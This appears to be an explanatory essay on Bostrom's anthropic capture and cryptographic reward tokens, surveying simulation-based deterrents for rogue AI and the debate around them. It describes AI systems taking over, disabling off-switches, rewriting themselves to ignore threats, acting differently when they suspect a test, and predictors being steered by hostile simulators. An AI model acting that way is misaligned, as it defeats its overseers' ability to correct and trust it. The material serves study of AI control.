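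Nelson imagined that by 2040 someone would have built either a friendly AI or a rogue one. The rogue AI would want to calculate some number to 400 decimal places and would be about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to do it. Nelson promised that if the friendly AI came first, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI, with the same beliefs and observations the original would have had. If the copy tried to destroy humanity, he would switch it off before it finished. If it reformed, he would let it complete the calculation. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure it wasn't the copy.

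The example suits the argument because the goal is resource-satiable and a calculation inside a simulation is still a calculation. But Turchin points out that the rogue AI may not believe that anyone will ever build a friendly AI, that Nelson will have access to one, or that a friendly AI could model the rogue AI. Nelson also made a more flexible promise. He would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best in 2007, and then act as if he had made that one. This spares him from designing the perfect offer, but it doesn't show that he will be able to keep it.

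Turchin's long message to AIs is meant to work without Nelson's proposal. It gives around forty arguments for sparing humanity. One is that a friendly AI somewhere in the universe may already be testing other AIs in simulations. Another is that a simulation may lie inside further simulations, so an AI that breaks out of one cannot be sure that it has reached the real world. Turchin estimates that publishing the text improves humanity's chances of survival by roughly 1%. That seems optimistic, because an AI would know that he wrote it to influence AIs, and should change its mind only to the extent that such texts make real tests more likely.

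Matolcsi's plan changes the payment. He wants a successful future civilisation to give each simulated AI that spares its humans ten planets in the real universe. This gives even a paperclip maximiser a reason to cooperate, because its reward is no longer confined to the simulation. It gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is not, so it should spare Earth when

10 × s > 1 − s,

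or when the probability of being in such a simulation is above about 9%. Bostrom's assumption that an insatiable AI has little to gain in a simulation fails if the simulators pay outside it. The price for humanity is high, though. A civilisation that succeeds must give away planets it could have used, and where the AI wins, people keep Earth and lose nearly everything else.

### Refusing to listen

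In 2010 a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that Nelson's plan would defeat itself. A rogue AI has an incentive to rewrite itself, before it first looks at the outside world, so that it cannot understand such threats. Anyone who simulated it would then find that threats had no effect.

Another commenter replied by calculating when being deaf to the threat would help an AI. Such an AI can succeed only if its world is real, because the simulators will otherwise switch it off. Its chance of success is therefore the chance that a takeover works multiplied by the probability that its world is real. With the earlier figures of 0.999 for takeover and 0.95 for cooperation, being deaf to the threat is better than cooperating only if the AI thinks the probability of being in a simulation is less than about 4.9%. An AI that confident its world is real would have ignored the simulators anyway.

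But the calculation assumes that the simulators will keep punishing AIs that no punishment can influence. If they test only AIs they expect to influence, the others face no punishment. For the calculation to hold, the simulators would have to commit to testing those AIs too, and spend resources on simulations that change nobody's behaviour.

Offering rewards avoids part of this problem. An AI may gain by being an agent that nobody can threaten, but if it ignores offers it only loses the reward. Matolcsi rejects threats, mostly on moral grounds, and would let even an uncooperative simulated AI keep running on a server if ethics required it. He accepts that a clever AI might refuse to give in to threats, but argues that his plan contains none.

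### Implanting the belief

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, treats the belief in simulators as a weakness that developers might deliberately build into an AI. An "Achilles heel" is a delusion that can be implanted, lasts, and causes bad decisions in unusual situations but little harm elsewhere. An AI that believed its simulators might shut it down would behave as if it had an off-switch it could not protect. This would be useful because most goals give an AI reason to disable an off-switch it can reach.

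Developers could teach an AI to believe that it might be in a simulation, for instance by telling it that they had simulated its predecessors before building them. In Bostrom's Box 8, the AI's doubt is a reasonable response to its evidence, so calling it a delusion goes further than he does. This distinction matters in practice because a more capable AI is more likely to correct a mistake than to abandon a justified uncertainty.

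Casper doubts that the belief would last without help, because an AI that never sees the simulators step in should gradually conclude that there are none. Suppose it starts out 50% confident that there are simulators who reward cooperation and who would have a 10% chance of revealing themselves each year. After ten uneventful years, its confidence falls to about 26%. After 27 years, it drops below the 5.8% threshold, and the AI that wants 45 paperclips takes over. This would not happen if the AI expected simulators to stay hidden until it rebelled, because it would then expect the same silence whether or not they existed.

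### When only the real world matters

Some AIs might not care what happens in a simulation. Donald Hobson raised this in response to an early version of Turchin's message. If an AI values only its effects on the real world, and its actions in a simulation have none, it should behave as though its world were real. Kovarik and colleagues make a similar point about a 2004 thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr. Evil may be a simulated copy who faces torture if he doesn't cooperate. If he cares only about the real world, the threat gives him no reason to cooperate, even if he is the copy.

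One of Turchin's replies is that developers test most AIs before releasing them. An AI's behaviour in the simulation may decide whether it ever acts in the real world. Kovarik and colleagues give an exact analysis of a related case, in which an agent's behaviour in a simulation affects how another agent treats it in reality.

The argument starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players are two AIs, which watch a simulation of themselves playing before they choose. A single simulation does not lead them to cooperate, because players who have watched one know that they are real, so they defect.

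The researchers therefore let the simulated players watch a simulation too. At each level, the device adds another layer with a fixed probability *p*. A player may see many games below it but never knows whether someone is watching from above. The probability that a player is real is always 1 − *p*, and only the real players' choices affect the payoffs.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with each round counting *p* times as much as the one before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. Cooperation can then survive for the same reason it does between people who expect to meet again. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Both players cooperate until they see a defection, then always defect. If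 *p* is 0.99, a player who defects has a 1% chance of being real and getting 5. Otherwise the players above see the defection, and the real game ends in mutual defection. The expected payoff from defecting is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, well below the 3 from cooperating.

So agents that care only about reality can still have a reason to behave well in case they are simulated. But the proof also allows bad outcomes. Mutual defection remains stable, as do arrangements in which one player exploits the other, for instance whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use such a device only if everyone gains from it, since each player would have to agree to take part, but an AI in Box 8 has no such choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation also collapses if the players know the maximum number of layers, because a player who sees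 that many games below it knows it is real.

### Models that suspect a test

The closest parallel researchers have observed is language models suspecting that they are being tested. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often reasoned that they were in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so it may explain part of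 the improvement. This resembles anthropic capture in that a suspected observer changes what an AI does. But developers are real, and a model can learn from its training what they reward and what their tests look like, while it has no such experience of an unknown simulator. A model that behaves well because it recognises tests may also stop when it recognises real use, whereas anthropic capture works only on an AI that never becomes sure that its world is real.

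## How the two ideas have been cited and misread

Most people who have written about *Superintelligence* either skip cryptographic reward tokens and anthropic capture or explain them in a few lines. Neither idea has led to an ongoing dispute. Writers who later used the ideas often changed them, sometimes apparently without noticing.

### Summaries and reviews

John Danaher wrote the most favourable response to the tokens. In his 2014 summary for IEET, he sets the other incentive methods aside to concentrate on them and calls them Bostrom's "most interesting proposal". He likes that there is an argument one can follow, and quotes the passage with the 99% and 2% figures in full. He repeats Bostrom's view that the scheme would not necessarily contain the danger. He never uses the phrase "anthropic capture", and mentions the AI's uncertainty about whether it is simulated only as the last of three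 reasons why the tokens might fail. Box 8 of *Superintelligence* presents a more hopeful possibility, that the same uncertainty might restrain the AI.

The organiser of the reading group *Superintelligence 13* described each idea in one sentence. The sentence on tokens presents two alternatives, cryptographic rewards, which prevent wireheading, and heavily discounted rewards, which discourage long-term plots, but Bostrom uses both at once. The participants mostly discussed other control methods, though one was surprised that so few people had asked what an AI would do if it were 25%, 50% or 75% sure that it was in a simulation.

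The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines anthropic capture accurately but omits the conditions that the AI's goal must be modest and that the simulators must want the AI to cooperate with its makers. A companion entry, *Capability control method*, lists anthropic capture among the incentive methods, as Bostrom does. Both entries call it a "method", which suggests that somebody applies it. In Bostrom's Box 8, the developers need not do anything and might never learn that the AI was holding back.

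In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) calls the book by far the best work on its subject but mentions neither proposal. His general criticism applies to both, since he says that none of the better solutions is detailed enough for anyone to implement soon. This is a little harsh on the tokens, because a programmer could generate the numbers and their fingerprints in an afternoon, although nobody knows how to build an AI whose goal is to obtain them.

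Other reviewers also did not discuss the two ideas. One praised Bostrom's catalogue of control methods and singled out tripwires, oracles and genies. Another rejected the aim of controlling a superior mind and complained that thought experiments about superintelligence ignore the limits of computation, as if P equalled NP. That complaint does not apply to the reward tokens, which work only if some problems stay too hard for the AI to solve.

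One forum commenter who recommended the tokens thought they might help as part of a wider set of limits and incentives but would not be enough alone. When someone asked how people could generate numbers that an AI could not reproduce, the commenter replied that it would probably depend on the AI's architecture. A better answer is to generate the numbers from physical noise, which leaves no procedure for the AI to repeat. The makers then have to worry instead about the leftover traces that Bostrom describes in note 12.

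### Why they seem exotic

To understand the tokens, readers have to imagine a mind that wants strings of digits above all else. Danaher remarks that the numbers would be nearly meaningless to people. The goal is deliberately odd, because Shulman argues for whatever goal is easiest to engineer, but the oddity makes the scheme look more like a puzzle than a safety measure. Anthropic capture is strange because the reward comes from beings whom neither the AI nor its makers can observe.

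No one has tested either idea on a superintelligence, and no one could today. Other methods in the chapter at least suggest a first experiment. A participant in the reading group proposed running a stripped-down AI at a hundredth of the speed of a human brain, in a game world built for it, and redesigning it if it became threatening. No one can run a similar trial with unseen simulators.

Researchers could still test whether believing in simulators changes what a model does. Habdank (2026) proposes such an experiment in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, built around a worldview called Simulation Theology. In this worldview, our universe is a training run whose operator uses human lives as training data, much as engineers train robots in simulated worlds. The operator would have no reason to continue the run if people died out or lost their freedom. Ending the run would also end the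 AI, so the AI has a stake in protecting humanity.

The experiment would compare nine versions of the same model. One would learn the full worldview, another only that somebody is always watching, and a third the same rules of conduct with no story behind them. A fourth would learn an equally elaborate cosmology unrelated to good behaviour. If the fourth did as well as the first, the content of the theology would not explain the improvement. Habdank reports no results yet. Even a clear success would not show whether a superintelligence would keep taking the worldview seriously.

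### How "anthropic capture" changed its meaning

Habdank cites Box 8 and uses "anthropic capture" as Bostrom does, to mean a restraint on an AI. He adds a useful warning from the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that people who might be simulated should live more for today, try to be entertaining and care less about others. Believing in simulators does not make people considerate unless they also have a view of what the simulators want.

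Habdank therefore chooses humanity as the purpose of the simulation because that choice would make an AI protect people, and he would tell the AI that this was his reason. This is honest, but it weakens the argument, because an AI that weighed the possible simulators by how likely they are, as the AI in Box 8 does, would have little reason to favour a purpose that somebody picked for its good effects.

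His condition for deterrence has a similar weakness. Let *p* be the probability the AI gives to the theology, *q* the chance that a harmful plan would provoke the operator, *L* the value the AI places on the run continuing, and *G* what it expects to gain from the plan. It holds back when

pqL > G.

If *p* is 5% and *q* is 20%, the AI must value the run at more than a hundred times the gain. Habdank replies that the AI should be cautious because it cannot see how much harm the operator will tolerate, and so cannot know *q*. But the AI can still estimate *q*, and Habdank accepts that human history contains a great deal of harm that did not end the run. That record would reassure an AI planning harm on a familiar scale, but not one planning to exterminate humanity.

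*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses the same phrase for a danger. The paper considers using a powerful language model purely as a predictor. Its operators describe an observation, such as a web page containing a finished solution to a research problem, and the model predicts what the page would contain. The model has no goal in the world that anyone could reward. It only predicts what its data source, which the paper compares to a camera, would show next.

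If the predictor comes to believe that a simulation produces its data, its best prediction depends on what the simulators will do, and it may predict that they will suddenly alter the world. A hostile future AI could exploit this by running many simulations of the predictor and choosing what happens in them. If the predictor thought it was probably in one of them, the hostile AI could get it to output almost anything, and the predictor's real operators would read that output as a forecast.

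Unlikely requests make this worse. In an example with invented numbers, the predictor starts by giving a one-in-a-million chance to a simulation whose makers would arrange for a random number generator to produce thirty ones in a row. Luck alone would produce that run about once in a billion tries. If the operators tell the predictor that the run has occurred, and it considers no other explanation, it should assign the simulation about a thousand times the probability of luck. The operators want to ask about improbable things, since a page that already exists is of little use to them, but each improbable detail raises the probability the predictor gives to the wrong explanation.

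To reduce the related risk that the model will imitate a hostile AI, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking it about a past in which no such AI was likely to exist. They find no similar method for simulations, because anything the operators specify could also happen inside one. They would prefer a predictor that models its data source as a particular physical process and never as a simulation. They expect that developers would need to inspect the model's internal workings to be confident that they had such a predictor.

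Hubinger and colleagues don't cite Bostrom where they discuss anthropic capture, but the two uses share a mechanism. In both, an AI thinks it may be in a simulation, and the simulators it imagines gain influence over it. Bostrom considers simulators who favour cooperation, and Hubinger and colleagues consider hostile ones. The participant in the 2014 reading group who asked about "misanthropic capture" had already seen that the mechanism could work either way. The remedies conflict, though, because Bostrom's argument depends on an AI that cannot dismiss the simulation hypothesis, while a safe predictor would ignore it.

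By 2024 "anthropic capture" had acquired another meaning in writing about safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. Some safety cases rely on AIs watching one another. For instance, two watchdogs might monitor an agent, so that all three would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe. Writing about such cases has used the term for a trick by which one AI coerces another, citing Bostrom. The citation is a mistake, because no AI in Box 8 threatens another. A threat to simulate and punish a watchdog would be closer to Elga's story of Dr. Evil.

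### Coins, text and blood

The word "token" now suggests cryptocurrency, and at least one paper has moved Bostrom's idea closer to that meaning. *A path to AI* (2017) quotes his definition and credits Shulman with the concept, then proposes using a cryptographic token to prove who owns a person's digital records, such as notes from a therapy session. Bostrom's tokens are not proof of ownership and have no market.

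The same paper contains a more serious misunderstanding. It compares a stream of tokens to the blood that carries oxygen to the brain, in that the system stops when the stream stops. But an AI built to Bostrom's design does not need tokens to keep running. If the operators cut off the supply for good, the AI would keep all its abilities but lose its reason to cooperate, which might be the most dangerous moment in the arrangement.

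It is easier now than in 2014 to mistake Bostrom's reward tokens for cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) reports that the exchange Coinbase carried out a transaction between AI agents in 2024, and that the market value of tokens related to such agents then passed $70 billion. Paying an AI in coins would be closer to Forethought's plan for wages than to Bostrom's scheme, because the AI could spend the coins.

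Readers might also confuse reward tokens with the tokens of a language model, which are the words and parts of words it reads and writes, though no case of this confusion is documented. A language model produces thousands of text tokens, whereas the scheme depends on the AI being unable to produce any reward tokens. A 256-bit reward token written in decimal would have up to 78 digits, which a language model would probably handle as dozens of text tokens.

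### Names and claims

"Anthropic" can cause a similar mix-up. In Bostrom's phrase, it refers to reasoning about one's own place in the world. It has nothing to do with the AI company Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, seven years after the book came out. A newcomer could reasonably take "anthropic capture" to mean that the company had gained control of a regulator. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds to the confusion by listing Anthropic as the employer of its first author, Evan Hubinger. The root of "anthropic" means "human", and Casper admits in a footnote to a "slight abuse of etymology" in applying the word to an AI's beliefs about its own origins.

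Press coverage encourages the belief that Bostrom thinks we live in a simulation. Al-Sibai, in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, correctly writes that we "may be" living in one, but the headline makes the idea sound like a doctrine he founded. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, introduces him as a driving force behind the simulation argument, which leaves room for other conclusions. Box 8 does not depend on Bostrom's opinion, since only the AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation matters there.

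Bostrom treats capability control in general as a stopgap and does not promise that either idea will solve the control problem, though some readers may also take them for solutions. *A path to AI* comes close to this misreading, since it assigns its stream of tokens to a module meant to ensure that the system poses no existential threat.

### The comparison with Roko's basilisk

Readers familiar with internet culture may be reminded of Roko's basilisk, although nobody seems to have confused it with Bostrom's ideas in print. In July 2010 Roko Mijic posted a thought experiment on LessWrong about a future superintelligence that is otherwise benevolent but might commit itself to punishing everyone who had heard that it could exist and had not worked to create it. The threat is supposed to motivate people before the AI exists, and people become exposed to it by reading about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky,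 who founded the forum, deleted the post and banned the subject for five years, which helped to make it famous.

In the basilisk, an AI threatens people so that they will build it, whereas in Box 8, an AI that people have already built restrains itself because of what somebody else might do to it, and no person is under threat. Nelson's promise to switch off a simulated rogue AI is closer to the basilisk because it also uses a future punishment to influence someone now, but it targets the AI.

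Yudkowsky objected that a friendly superintelligence, once it existed, would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment. The same objection applies to Matolcsi's ten planets, because a civilisation that has already survived gains nothing by handing them over. Matolcsi's proposal therefore relies on people keeping their promises. The simulators in Box 8 have made no promise, so they need another reason to reward cooperation.

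Critics often treat the basilisk as a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, however small the chance of receiving it. Anthropic capture is a different argument, although it can look like the wager with simulators in place of God. Bostrom's AI has a modest goal and no prospect of an infinite reward, so small probabilities have little effect on its decisions.
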